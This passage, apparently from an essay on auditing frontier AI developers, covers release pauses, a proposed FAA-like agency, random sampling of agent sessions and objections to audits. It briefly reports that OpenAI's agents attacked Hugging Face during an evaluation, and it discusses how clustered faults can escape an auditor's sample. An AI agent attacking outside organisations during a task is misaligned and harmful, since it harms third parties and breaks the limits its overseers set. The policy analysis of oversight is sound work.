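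| Meta, by September | The release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg |

These cases show that a company can change a commercial launch date. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before release and gave up a planned launch. The August pauses are weaker evidence, because they followed attacks on outside organisations, and any company would have been embarrassed to carry on as before. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest training run restarted, so pausing one part of the work doesn't necessarily delay every launch.

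The companies made all five decisions themselves, so the table can't show how they would respond to an outside auditor whose finding they disputed. It also can't show how often a worrying result changed nothing, because companies don't announce the delays they considered and rejected. An outsider's power to insist matters in cases like Davis-Besse, where FirstEnergy resisted an early shutdown because it thought the danger was small.

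Amodei wants governments to have such a power. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he proposes mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas of risk, and an agency, patterned on the FAA, that could block or withdraw a model. The EU's AI Office already has comparable powers. But a right to delay release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. To prevent such incidents, the agency would also need the right to pause training and internal use, and on-site evaluators who could tell it when to do so.

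The right would need limits as well, or companies could face queues like those English builders faced. A deadline that starts only once the company has supplied the model and all the records would put more of the burden of delay on the party that can avoid it.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay is sensible for a flaw that hackers could use, but it should have a fixed limit. If disclosure is slow, a model may be on sale for much of its useful life before customers learn what was wrong with it.

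### Management and random samples

Examining a company's management probably carries over to frontier AI better than examining its products. A company's rules for approving a release change more slowly than its models, so an auditor's findings about the rules stay true for longer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Testing a single product shortly before launch would have missed most of that use.

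An auditor at the second level would read the checklist for a release, interview the people who made the decision and repeat some of the company's tests. This should catch a company that skips its own procedures, but it won't help when a procedure is followed correctly and is based on a mistake, such as the errors in PG&E's pipe records.

Random checking also works if auditors sample records of what the models did. As with test runs, about 3,000 randomly chosen sessions are enough to catch most faults that occur in one in 1,000 sessions, whether the company ran 100,000 sessions or 100 million. A small team can therefore check a very large company for fairly common faults, but the same sample has only a 0.3% chance of including a fault that occurs in one in a million sessions.

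Faults may also cluster, like the bad valves in one building. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were all taking part in the same evaluation, so a sample drawn from the whole company's work could easily have missed them. Auditors could reduce that risk by taking a few sessions from every project. They should draw the sample themselves from a complete list. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking the list for gaps by accounting for the computing power the company used, although they say this is technically difficult.

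### Objections to auditing AI

Some sceptics think that comparing AI with aircraft or reactors leads people to expect too much from audits. The FAA certifies an aircraft against detailed standards that engineers wrote after decades of accidents. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no accepted set of sufficiently detailed auditing criteria. If nobody knows what a safe model looks like, a certificate could reassure people without good reason, and a company might release a dangerous model more confidently because an auditor had approved it.

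This is a good argument against pass-or-fail certificates, but not against audits. An auditor doesn't need a complete theory of safe AI to establish whether a company ran the tests it claimed, or whether managers overruled a warning. Bank examiners are a better comparison in this respect, because they judge how a changing business manages its risks. But the comparison makes the present arrangements for auditing AI look better than they are, since a bank, unlike an AI company, can't choose its examiners or send them away.

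Others worry that audits would slow useful work. Delaying a release also delays its benefits, including help finding software flaws before attackers do. Small companies may find the paperwork hardest to afford. California and New York apply some requirements only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but startups dispute that this spares them, according to Lawfare. For example, customers or investors could demand the same audits from companies below the threshold.

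For a company at the threshold, a $1 million audit would take 0.2% of its revenue, so the fee is a minor objection, but delay could cost much more. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, also quoted by Global Security Mag, answers that a model going rogue is itself a business risk and that good governance helps a company last. OpenAI's paused training runs support him, because the company lost weeks of work to the incidents before the pauses without any regulator ordering it to stop.

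The delay an audit adds will depend on when it starts. Evaluators who arrive a week before launch can only hold up the release or rush their work. If they have followed the training from the beginning, they can raise a problem while the company can still fix it without missing the launch date. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to do this, but Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are too short to follow a model through development.
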